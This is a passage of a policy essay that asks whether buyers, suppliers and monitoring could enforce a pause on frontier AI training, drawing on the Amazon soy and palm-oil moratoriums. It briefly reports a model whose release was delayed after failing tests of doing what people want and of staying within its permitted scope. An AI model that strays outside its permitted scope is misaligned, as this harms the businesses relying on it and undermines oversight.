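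Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). Anthropic did not name the five customers, so campaigners would first have to identify them, much as Greenpeace identified Cargill's buyers.

Businesses are already switching AI developers. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* cites data from OpenRouter, a service that gives companies access to many different models. Among about 120,000 companies using Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools, Anthropic's share of spending fell from three-quarters at the start of 2026 to about half in September. David Zhu, who runs the startup Reevo, said his company was moving towards OpenAI to save money and depend less on any one developer. Price matters to many other customers too. Use of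 OpenAI's cheaper Luna model rose roughly tenfold when the company cut its price by 80%, Friar said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source*.

Some customers have also objected when an AI company withheld capabilities. In June 2026 Anthropic released a powerful model called Claude Fable 5 and quietly reduced its performance for customers building their own AI software or hardware. The official purpose was to keep rival laboratories and foreign adversaries from using the model to improve their technology. But developers suspected that Anthropic wanted to keep its best technology for its own products, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*. After complaints, Anthropic agreed to tell customers when they were getting a weaker model.

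Customers' suspicion of AI developers would be a problem for a pause on releases. Anthropic already sells coding and design tools that compete with its customers' products, and Semafor's *The mistrust of AI labs bubbles over* describes a wider fear among companies that AI developers will learn their business and then replace them. If a developer finished a model and declined to sell it, those companies might assume it was keeping an advantage for itself. A pause on training would be easier to defend to them, because the developer would have no better model to keep.

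When developers talked about slowing down, the reaction from customers was not encouraging. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to pace its progress, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported him. The news site The Information soon reported that the talk had worried some startup customers (Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*). Many startups build products on these models and count on each new one to improve what they sell, so they have reason to worry about a slowdown. But "some" could mean a handful, and worried customers may not cancel anything.

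The same month, Anthropic was considering a new release to counter the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to three people quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*. Astra had taken about 13% of the enterprise AI spending tracked by Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. Anthropic was still checking the new model's safety as part of the decision. But the timing suggests that business customers were pulling the company towards a faster release just after its chief executive had argued for a slower pace. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

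Startups are unlikely to put pressure on AI developers as McDonald's did on its suppliers, because AI is often their main product. Large companies with well-known brands are more promising. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic. That is a trivial sum for companies of that size, though some spend far more. JPMorgan Chase, a bank that Brockman named as a recent OpenAI partner, has a valuable reputation and does not sell AI. A campaign could tell the bank's customers which AI developer it pays, as Greenpeace told McDonald's customers what its chickens had been fed.

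The diners' reaction probably would not carry over to AI. A bank using a chatbot to write code is not shocking in itself the way a felled forest or a dead orangutan is. Campaigners would have to persuade people that ordinary use of AI today funds something dangerous later, and they would have to tell the bank what to do about it.

### No clean version to buy

When McDonald's objected to soy from newly cleared forest, Cargill could sell it soy from older fields. A bank that objected to the training of ever more capable models would have no such alternative to ask for. The models on sale today already exist and would stay on sale during a pause. The campaign objects to models that developers have not finished, which customers cannot yet refuse to buy.

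The soy traders' promise also concerned the future, but it was easy to keep because soy from newly cleared land would be no better than other soy. A bank that promised never to buy an AI model more capable than today's would find the promise harder to keep each year, as its competitors began using stronger models.

Some companies could put up with older models for a while. Many found in 2026 that they didn't need the most advanced model for most tasks, which is partly why cheap ones sold so well. But Martin Casado, an investor in AI startups, predicts that developers will keep their strongest models for themselves and sell smaller ones distilled from them, meaning trained on the larger models' answers. If he is right, a customer who bought only small models would still be funding the training of large ones.

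A buyer could instead refuse to buy anything from a developer that was training models above an agreed level. Wilmar's pledge treated palm oil growers similarly, but Wilmar could find other suppliers. If every frontier developer were training a more capable model, the bank would have to do without all of them. It might run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. Several Chinese companies make good ones, but those companies are also trying to catch up with the leaders.

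Customers have even less influence over models that a developer keeps for internal use. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan. A model built for that work could speed up research for months without going on sale. Anthropic also had about $132 billion in cash and easily sold investments at the end of June, so it could keep training models for some time even if many customers left.

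These difficulties would ease once some developers had paused. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training and a third company carried on, buyers could refuse to deal with the third and buy from the two that had paused. They would still give up a better model, but the gap would be small early in a pause. Customers may therefore be more useful for maintaining a pact than for winning one. They could also help to start one by promising in advance to stay with any developer that paused, which would reduce developers' fear of losing sales.

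### Security, public contracts and opinion

Buyers care about some of the same things as campaigners. A company that lets an AI system act on its behalf wants it to follow instructions and stay out of files it has no permission to open. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did badly on tests of how well it does what people want, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026). Most business customers would have had little use for a model with that fault.

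Large buyers could build on this by refusing any new model that outside testers had not approved. This condition would apply to a product they might buy, and their security departments would have reason to support it. It would fit the demand for a pause that begins when a model fails a safety test, but it would affect only the model's release, since the developer could keep training the model or use it internally. Buyers' interests also differ from campaigners' on how cautious a model should be. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and stopping it from giving up too easily. Customers would complain about a model that gave up too easily, even if it was safer.

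Public bodies could go further, because they spend a great deal and can write policy into their contracts. A government could buy only from developers that accepted outside evaluators or had joined a pact. But governments can also use their power as customers to punish restraint, as the Pentagon dispute showed. Anthropic asked for legal guarantees about how the military would use its model. The Trump administration refused and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon turned to ChatGPT for its classified work (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). Brazilian states similarly used tax benefits to punish the soy traders who kept to their pact. A city or a European ministry might reward restraint instead, but its contracts would have to be large enough to make up for any that a developer lost in Washington.

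Campaigners also cite opinion polls that show support for slowing AI down. These polls are a poor guide to what customers will do, because respondents can support a slower pace without giving anything up. ChatGPT passed one billion weekly users in the same year that a well-publicised campaign urged people to abandon it. But Greenpeace only needed McDonald's to fear public disapproval, which did not require most diners to stop eating there. Polls could make a bank or a city council fear the same thing, even while most people went on using ChatGPT.

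## Are there few enough AI developers for a pact?

About five American companies and six Chinese ones build the most capable AI models, so a campaign would have few firms to persuade, but it would need nearly all of them. Soy traders with most of the market could protect most of the forest, whereas a single AI developer that kept training could overtake its paused rivals within months. A pact among only the American companies could probably last a few months before a Chinese developer caught up, or perhaps a year if Chinese developers depend on American models as heavily as some researchers think.

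### How a few traders controlled thousands of farms

Members of the two soy trade associations, Abiove and Anec, bought about 90% of the soy grown in the Amazon. Global Canopy's *Amazon Soy Moratorium* (2025) explains that they also promised not to finance soy from newly cleared land, so a farmer who planted soy there could lose credit as well as customers. Independent auditors reviewed the traders' supplier lists, according to NewsNation's *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land*. A farmer who had signed nothing could still clear forest, but would then have to sell to one of the few buyers outside the pact.

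Palm oil has even more growers. More than 7 million smallholders worldwide make their living mainly from oil palm, according to IISD's *2023 Global Market Report Palm Oil* (2023), but their oil passes through far fewer refineries. By 2020, NDPE policies covered about 83% of refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia, according to Mongabay's *Loopholes undermine palm oil industry's antideforestation pledges* (2026). Those two countries have 80% of the world's refining capacity, so the policies covered at least two-thirds of it.

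Chain Reaction Research's *Unsustainable palm oil faces increasing market access risks* calls refining the bottleneck of the trade. Refiners without a policy tend to be smaller, so a grower rejected by the others has few places to sell. In 2018, the refiner IFFCO dropped two growers that had repeatedly broken the rules, according to Aidenvironment's *NDPE Policies Cover 83 of Palm Oil Refining Market* (2024).

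Neither trade reached full coverage. Eight of the 25 largest refiners in Indonesia and Malaysia had no NDPE policy or failed to carry theirs out. Aidenvironment's *Spot market allows deforestation linked palm oil to enter NDPE supply chains* (2024) found that six of the ten palm oil companies that cleared the most forest in 2019 still sold into supply chains with such policies. Companies cleared about 31,000 hectares for palm oil in Indonesia in 2025. The pledges could still do some good, because a forest that one company spares stays standing even if another company fells a different one.

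### Counting the developers

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The table gives scores for leading developers' models up to spring 2026 and shows which developers' leaders endorsed pacing on 12 September, the day Amodei published the first of his two essays on the subject.

| Developer | Country | Model | Score | Leader endorsed pacing that day |
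|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 159 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US and UK | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 157 | Yes |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 156 | Yes |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark (April 2026) | 155 | No |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 152 | No |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max (April 2026) | 150 | No |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | GLM-5.1 (April 2026) | 150 | No |
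| xAI | US | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 147 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | 146 | No |

The top four are too close to rank with confidence. Epoch's margin of error puts GPT-5.5 Pro between 156 and 167, and Meta's model falls just outside that range. The scores for xAI and DeepSeek are for older models, so they understate what those companies can do now. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* also names ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent among the companies building China's AI.

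Developers have since replaced all of these models, but American developers remain ahead. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives later scores from another index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta score in between. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly hurt the Chinese models, which explains part of the gap.

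Europe adds little to the count. In May 2025, the French company Mistral released a model that scored about 135 on Epoch's index, roughly 12 points below OpenAI's o3, released the month before. A campaign could leave Mistral until later, although a long pause would give it time to catch up.

AI is therefore about as concentrated as the soy trade was by number of firms, and it may be more concentrated by compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, that the leading American developers have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. If all the American developers joined a pact, it would cover about 94% of the two countries' combined compute, a larger share than the soy traders had of Amazon soy. That may still not be enough. Covering 90% worked for soy because each purchase affected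 its own piece of land, but the remaining 6% of compute belongs to Chinese companies that have stayed within months of the leaders.

### Who has endorsed pacing

Four of the five American developers endorsed pacing within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published his essay in the morning. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied that "Dario is right", although he had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman agreed that afternoon. In the evening Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but "the details need working through".

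Of the American companies, only Meta did not join in. No Chinese developer joined in either, and Berkowitz notes that nothing similar was happening in China.

A supportive post commits a company to very little. David Sacks, a former Trump official who opposes a slowdown, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start pacing development without waiting for the government. Anthropic later delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI's leaders responded to Amodei's second essay by instead proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

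Some companies might also sign in bad faith. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says he doesn't know how to write a rule on risk reports that xAI or Meta would find hard to game if they chose to, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game it too. Amodei, the most prominent potential signatory, doesn't expect a voluntary pact to work by itself. He argues that only a law would make all the companies comply.

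### How quickly others could catch up

How long a pact's members could safely pause depends on how far they lead the nearest developer outside it. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in his November essay that American developers are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In a separate analysis, it found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

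These two averages describe many of the same companies, because Chinese developers make the strongest open-weight models. They differ partly because they cover different periods. Both may be too low. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American developers often use their best models internally for months before that, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison using private tests, suggests that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public tests indicate. Developers can train on public tests, or on questions like them, but not on private tests.

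Suppose the leaders stop for T months and a follower starts g months behind them. The follower carries on at speed s, where 1 means the pace at which the leaders used to improve and 0.5 means half that pace. When the pause ends:

follower's lead over the paused companies = s × T − g

A negative answer means that the follower is still behind. Here is how a 12-month pause would end:

| Follower's starting gap | If it keeps its full speed | If it slows to half speed |
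|---|---|---|
| 2 months (a close American rival) | Level after 2 months, ends 10 ahead | Level after 4 months, ends 4 ahead |
| 4 months (open-weight models in 2026) | Level after 4 months, ends 8 ahead | Level after 8 months, ends 2 ahead |
| 7 months (Chinese average since 2023) | Level after 7 months, ends 5 ahead | Ends 1 behind |
| 12 months (top of Amodei's range) | Level as the pause ends | Ends 6 behind |

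A follower is "eight months ahead" here if its models are as good as the leaders' would have been after eight more months of work at their old pace. The leaders would presumably want to restart before anyone passed them, so the longest pause they would accept is g, the follower's lag in months, divided by s, its speed relative to the leaders' old pace. With a follower four months behind, that limit is four months if the follower works at the leaders' old pace, or eight if it works at half that pace.

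The gaps also measure past progress. A four-month gap means that the leaders were at the follower's present level four months ago. The follower may take a different amount of time to make the same improvements, particularly if the leaders had more chips or used their own better models. How fast the follower is improving matters as much as how far behind it is, and is harder to estimate.

### How much followers copy

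A Chinese developer that keeps pace with American developers might not advance as fast if the American ones stopped. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese models' abilities into those built with domestic chips, talent and data and those derived from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (here, training on the answers of a rival's model).

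Copying of this kind can work very well. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. The article compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

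The IFP estimates from past relationships between compute and capability that a 16-fold advantage in compute should put American developers about 13 months ahead. The actual gap is about half that, and the IFP attributes the missing 6.5 months to distillation. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling of compute adds a little over three months to the lead. Distillation therefore helps the developers behind them as much as two doublings of compute would, or four times as many chips.

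If the IFP is right, a Chinese developer using only its own resources reaches each level of capability 13 months after the Americans. During a 12-month pause, it could keep copying the American models already on sale, which would bring it close to their level. To go further, it would have to train models as the leaders do now, by giving a model difficult problems and letting it experiment until it solves them. American firms use more than half of their compute for this kind of training, and Chinese firms have far less compute. The Chinese developer would therefore end the pause roughly level with the Americans, rather than five months ahead as in the worked example.

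The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes a similar argument for slowing down at home without waiting for China, because China would then have weaker American models to copy and less to steal. ChinaTalk also concludes that the United States could slow down and probably keep its lead, but it considers partial slowdowns and delayed releases, which are easier cases than a full stop. Amodei is more cautious, writing that if American companies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull ahead".

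Amodei's warning fits the first column of the table. I give it less weight for a pause of a few months than for one of a year or more.

The IFP's estimate is based on evidence that ChinaTalk calls scarce. It also may not hold during a pause, because researchers at the American companies involved could take their knowledge to whoever was still hiring. Mowshowitz, however, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks it is, especially when it comes to whether China would advance frontier AI much further.

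An American holdout would be harder to deal with than a Chinese one. Meta, xAI or Google would start a few months behind at most, with plenty of chips and no need to copy anyone. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* says that many of the field's main advances, including the methods behind today's language and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, and links this to their large supplies of compute. If Google stayed out of a 12-month pact, the first row of the table would apply to it, probably at full speed.

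### Why one holdout matters more in AI

A soy trader outside the pact could buy beans from newly cleared land, and some clearing moved elsewhere, but those purchases did not cancel out the savings in forest on other farms. If signatories handled 90% of the crop, the pact could deliver roughly 90% of its possible benefit. Campaigners could accept that a few firms refused to sign and try to persuade them later.

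Some dangers of AI can't be divided among developers in this way. If one model can help someone carry out a devastating cyberattack or build a biological weapon, it makes little difference that four other companies declined to train one. Open-weight release makes this worse, because the developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. 80,000 Hours expects China to take about six months to match Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that raised national security concerns in 2026. A pact with one capable holdout would only delay such dangers, which is useful only if people use the time to prepare defences.

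Other dangers do grow with the number of companies taking risks. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, limiting each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe to 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk independently for 18 months, the combined chance of a catastrophe would be about 42%. If only one company ran it, the chance would be about 17%. The true figures could be very different, but the comparison shows why an incomplete pact might still be worth having. It would be worth less if the holdout was the most careless company, which is plausible because careful companies are more likely to sign.

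An AI developer would also gain more by refusing to join than a soy trader did. Soy traders that held out could buy crops that most traders had refused, but many customers didn't want that soy. An AI developer that kept going while most others paused could end up with the best model in the world. Its chance of doing so would rise with each rival that signed, so the last company a campaign needed would have the strongest reason to refuse.

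## Could chip makers and cloud providers enforce a pause?

Chip makers and cloud providers could enforce a pause, since no frontier developer can train a leading model without them. But they are very unlikely to do so voluntarily, because AI drives most of their growth, several of them own shares in the developers, and Google trains frontier models itself. Campaigners have had more success against the data centres that house the chips, though mainly by blocking or delaying particular sites.

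### A tighter chokepoint than soy

The supply chain is narrowest at ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs for its most advanced chips. TSMC's position is nearly as strong. Among companies that make chips to other firms' designs, it had 72.5% of sales in Q2, followed by Samsung with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4% (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). These figures include simple chips for televisions, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI chip production. Nvidia, Google and Amazon all have TSMC make their AI chips, so a developer that switched between them would still depend on TSMC.

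AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and SK Hynix sold more than half in 2025. Chip design is less concentrated. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google's and Amazon's chips provided much of the rest. Google rents out its chips, called TPUs, and also sells them to other data-centre operators.

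Among cloud providers, Amazon had 26% of the market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Together they had 61%, close to the 60% of Brazil's soy that Cargill, Bunge and ADM controlled in 2006. But these shares cover all cloud services, and only about a third of the market is for AI. The ten largest providers now include two frontier developers, xAI (listed with SpaceX) with 3% and Anthropic with 2%, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

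Suppliers at the start of the chain have the fewest competitors, but their refusal to supply would take the longest to affect training and would stop the most work besides training. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Supplier | Concentration | When refusal would affect training | What else it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Only maker of the most advanced machines | After a year or more | New factories for phone and laptop chips |
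| TSMC | 72.5% of contract chipmaking | After several months | Little, if it refused only AI chips |
| Memory makers | Three firms | After several months | Chips for running existing models |
| Nvidia | More than 60% of AI computing power | After several months | Chips for running existing models |
| Cloud providers | Three firms with 61% | Within days | Only the services they cut off |

A cloud provider can halt a training run because it owns the computers. Nvidia can't do this with chips it has already sold, so developers could keep training on those.

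But a refusal by cloud providers would mainly affect OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders have both endorsed pacing, because Google, Meta and xAI run large data centres of their own. Campaigners would need Nvidia's help to restrain Meta and xAI, and even that would not stop Google, which trains on its own chips. Only TSMC, the memory makers or ASML could restrain all five American developers, and they could not do so quickly.

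### What suppliers would lose

Soy traders could switch to buying from older fields, but Nvidia has no comparable alternative to data-centre sales. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, data centres brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue, or 93%, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Nvidia also financially backs some customers so they can buy its equipment, and it could lose money if those customers' sales disappoint.

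Turning away one developer might cost a supplier very little at the moment. Demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply, and customers renewing rentals of its older Hopper chips have agreed to pay up to twice the original price. If Nvidia refused to supply OpenAI, it could probably sell the same chips to someone else. Turning away every frontier developer would cost more, because they would all stop buying chips for training at once. The computers they already had would also become available for other work, which would push rental prices down.

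The closest equivalent to soy grown on already cleared land would be compute that customers could use only for inference. The AI Futures Project proposes a law requiring developers to use a minimum share of their compute to serve outside customers. A minimum of 70% would slow development, and 100% would amount to a pause. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check how the chips were used. A cloud provider could put a similar limit in its contracts, but Nvidia would find it hard to enforce one after selling its chips, because the same chip can both train and run a model.

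Suppliers also own parts of the companies they would have to refuse to supply. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025. In November 2025, Nvidia and Microsoft promised to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic between them, and Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. Later funding rounds have changed the ownership percentages.

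A supplier that refused to serve a developer it partly owned would therefore lose the sale and reduce the value of its own investment. Investors could see the fall in value immediately in Anthropic's case, because its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A supplier might help a campaign by using its influence as an owner to argue for caution, but if it wanted its shares to rise, it would have little reason to do so before the developer's rivals had agreed to pause too.

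Long contracts make refusal even harder. At the end of September 2026, Google Cloud had about $560.8 billion in contracts for services it had not yet delivered, and expected more than 55% of that to become revenue within two years (Qian (2026), in *Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet Cloud Comparison*). The total was $240 billion at the end of 2025, according to TechRadar's *Cloud spending soars as hyperscalers up AI investment* (2026). The soy pact began with the next planting season, so the traders had few existing deals to break. A campaign could likewise ask cloud providers to add a pause clause only to new contracts, but developers have already secured compute for years ahead.

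Google has a further conflict of interest. If it stopped supplying Anthropic while still training its own Gemini models, it would be disabling a competitor, and Anthropic would have good reason to doubt that safety was the motive. Google could make the refusal credible by stopping its own training first, but it would then have already joined the pause as a developer.

### Nvidia's opposition to slowing down

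Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejected calls to slow down within days of Amodei's September essay. "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else," he told CBS News, as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. In the same interview, he said Nvidia would never ship a product before it was ready and put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero.

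Weeks earlier, Huang had advised any company that believed it was out of control to slow down or pause. In *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, Dina (2026) considers this close to what supporters of pacing want. I think his statement is much weaker, because Huang left the decision to each developer and promised nothing on Nvidia's behalf.

Replacing Huang would probably not change Nvidia's position. He resigned in November and returned within weeks. Colette Kress, the finance chief who ran the company in between, told investors that its growth plans were "completely still intact", according to *Nvidia CFO says 'everything is intact' as CEO Huang denies sharing secrets* (2026).

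Huang's statement to Congress in December is slightly more useful to campaigners. He supported access to both open and closed AI models, subject to appropriate evaluation and security safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*. A campaign could ask Nvidia to apply that principle to its own customers by selling its newest chips only to developers that let outside testers examine their models. Nvidia would still lose sales if a developer refused, but far fewer than under a ban on all frontier training.

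### Which suppliers have a brand to protect

Few people could name ASML, TSMC or SK Hynix, or avoid their products, and the same was true of Cargill in 2006. Nvidia is much better known, partly because it sells graphics cards to gamers. But sales outside data centres make up only 7% of its revenue, so even a total boycott by gamers would do little damage.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are more exposed to consumer pressure. In the third quarter of 2026, cloud services brought in about 23% of revenue at Amazon, 24% at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and 36% at Microsoft. All three sell to people who may have no interest in AI. Shoppers could cancel an Amazon subscription without giving up a chatbot, which avoids one difficulty QuitGPT faced. Of all the suppliers in the chain, these three companies most closely resemble McDonald's.

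But AI compute matters much more to Amazon than soy did to McDonald's. Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $17.8 billion that quarter, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects the division's revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. A boycott would have to be very large to outweigh that. Employees may be a better source of pressure, because cloud companies need skilled staff and staff can see some of what their employer does.

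### When Microsoft cut off a military customer

Microsoft gave way to a campaign of this kind in 2025. On 6 August the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The staff group No Azure for Apartheid was already campaigning against the company's work for the Israeli military. Later that month protesters set up a camp at Microsoft's headquarters and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired several of the employees involved, but it also hired a law firm to investigate the report.

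On 25 September, seven weeks after the Guardian published its report, Smith told staff that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of it and had stopped providing some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. A cloud provider can evidently act quickly against a government customer.

Microsoft made this change after journalists described one customer and one use that appeared to break its existing ban on mass surveillance of civilians. The staff campaign alone had not been enough. In May, Microsoft had said it had found no evidence of the military using its technology to harm people in Gaza. McDonald's had likewise acted only once others confirmed Greenpeace's findings.

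Microsoft's decision is much weaker evidence that a supplier would refuse a whole industry. Microsoft continued to provide other services to the Israeli military, and the customer it restricted accounted for a tiny part of its sales, while OpenAI is one of its largest customers. Ordinary cloud contracts also don't prohibit training a more capable model, so campaigners would have to get a new rule adopted before they could accuse anyone of violating it.

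It is also unclear whether the surveillance stopped. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's cloud soon after the first article, and that sources said it planned to use Amazon's instead. A frontier developer would find it harder to switch providers, because few companies can provide enough compute for a large training run. But as long as one of them was willing to supply the developer, the others would lose business by refusing, without causing a pause.

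### Opposition to data centres

Local campaigns against data centres have delayed far more construction than any campaign against AI companies. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026) puts the total for all of 2025 at about $156 billion. Stan's *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (2026) reports that 833 opposition groups were active across 49 states.

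These figures overstate how much computing capacity the industry lost, because they count delayed projects at full value alongside cancelled ones, even if a project opens only six months late. The wider industry has not visibly slowed. Cloud revenue grew by 55% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and the growth rate had risen for 12 quarters in a row. But data centres take a long time to build, so projects that stalled in early 2026 might not affect cloud revenue until 2027 or later.

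When a community opposes a data centre, the developer often looks for another way to build. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for a large data centre called Project Blue. The company behind it continued with the same site under county rules and changed the cooling system to use less water. Two months later Microsoft dropped a proposed site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, but said it would look for another in the area. These two cases don't show how much construction moves overall. To find out, researchers would have to trace each blocked project, as they did with soy.

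Some people expect a national ban to push construction abroad. Heffernan, in *AI Is Still a Buy*, points to data-centre projects in the United Arab Emirates, Japan, Malaysia and India. These projects show that companies can build elsewhere, but not that an American ban would cause them to move construction there, because they were building in those countries without one.

Opponents of new data centres also have different aims from people who want a pause. They mostly object to the effects on electricity bills, water and land. A developer could satisfy many of them by paying for its own power and using less water, and could then train any model it liked. Delaying new data centres slows the growth of compute, but developers can still train on the chips they already have, so the effect is closer to pacing than to a pause. Delays also restrict the compute available for running existing models.

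State and federal politicians could turn local opposition into statewide or national restrictions on data centres. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting the first. A bill in Congress, H.R. 9442, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws on the approval of AI products, worker protections and conditions for data centres. Investors seem to take the prospect of restrictions seriously. Nvidia's shares fell 9.3% on 5 November 2026, when leading Democrats called for restrictions on data centres, although three House committee chairmen also asked that day to question Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

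### Export controls

The US government already uses the chip supply chain to hold back AI development in China. On 16 November 2026 it extended its controls to data centres in other countries that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides these companies with computing power above a set limit. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, whereas the largest AI data centres contain hundreds of thousands of chips. Exporters must also check more closely who their customers are and how they use the chips.

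A pause campaign could learn from the design of this rule, which restricts who can use a large amount of compute rather than banning all chip sales. But the rule carries legal penalties, and chips may be getting past the controls even with those in place. US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, since 2024 over possible violations. Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, including transactions with a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. It denies wrongdoing, and Huang says that to his knowledge it did not divert chips to China.

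Export controls also hold back Chinese developers while leaving American ones free to continue, whereas a voluntary refusal by suppliers would favor Chinese developers. If ASML, TSMC and Nvidia stopped supplying frontier developers everywhere, Chinese companies could still buy less advanced but improving chips from Huawei and SMIC. SMIC's sales rose 20% in a single quarter of 2026.

Huang argues that the existing export controls already risk giving Huawei a protected market in which to develop competing products, but he told Congress that Nvidia must obey them unconditionally. Nvidia will therefore give up sales when the law requires it, but a campaign would have to persuade it to do so voluntarily.

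## Could outsiders tell whether a developer had stopped?

Outsiders could tell whether a developer had stopped releasing AI models, but not whether it had stopped training them. Satellites can find a data centre and help to estimate its power supply, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or running existing ones for customers. To check a pause on training, outsiders would have to see the company's internal records. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators internal access, but for other purposes and with limits on what they can see or publish.

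### How the traders checked soy

Brazil's space agency, INPE, was already mapping each year's new clearings in the Amazon from satellite images, and it published the maps. The Soy Moratorium's working group, which included traders, environmental groups and public bodies, used these maps to identify land that had lost its forest after July 2008. It looked at clearings of at least 25 hectares in municipalities that grew at least 5,000 hectares of soy. A 25-hectare clearing, equal to a square 500 metres on each side, fills nearly 280 pixels in an image where each pixel covers 30 metres by 30, so there can be little doubt about whether the forest has gone.

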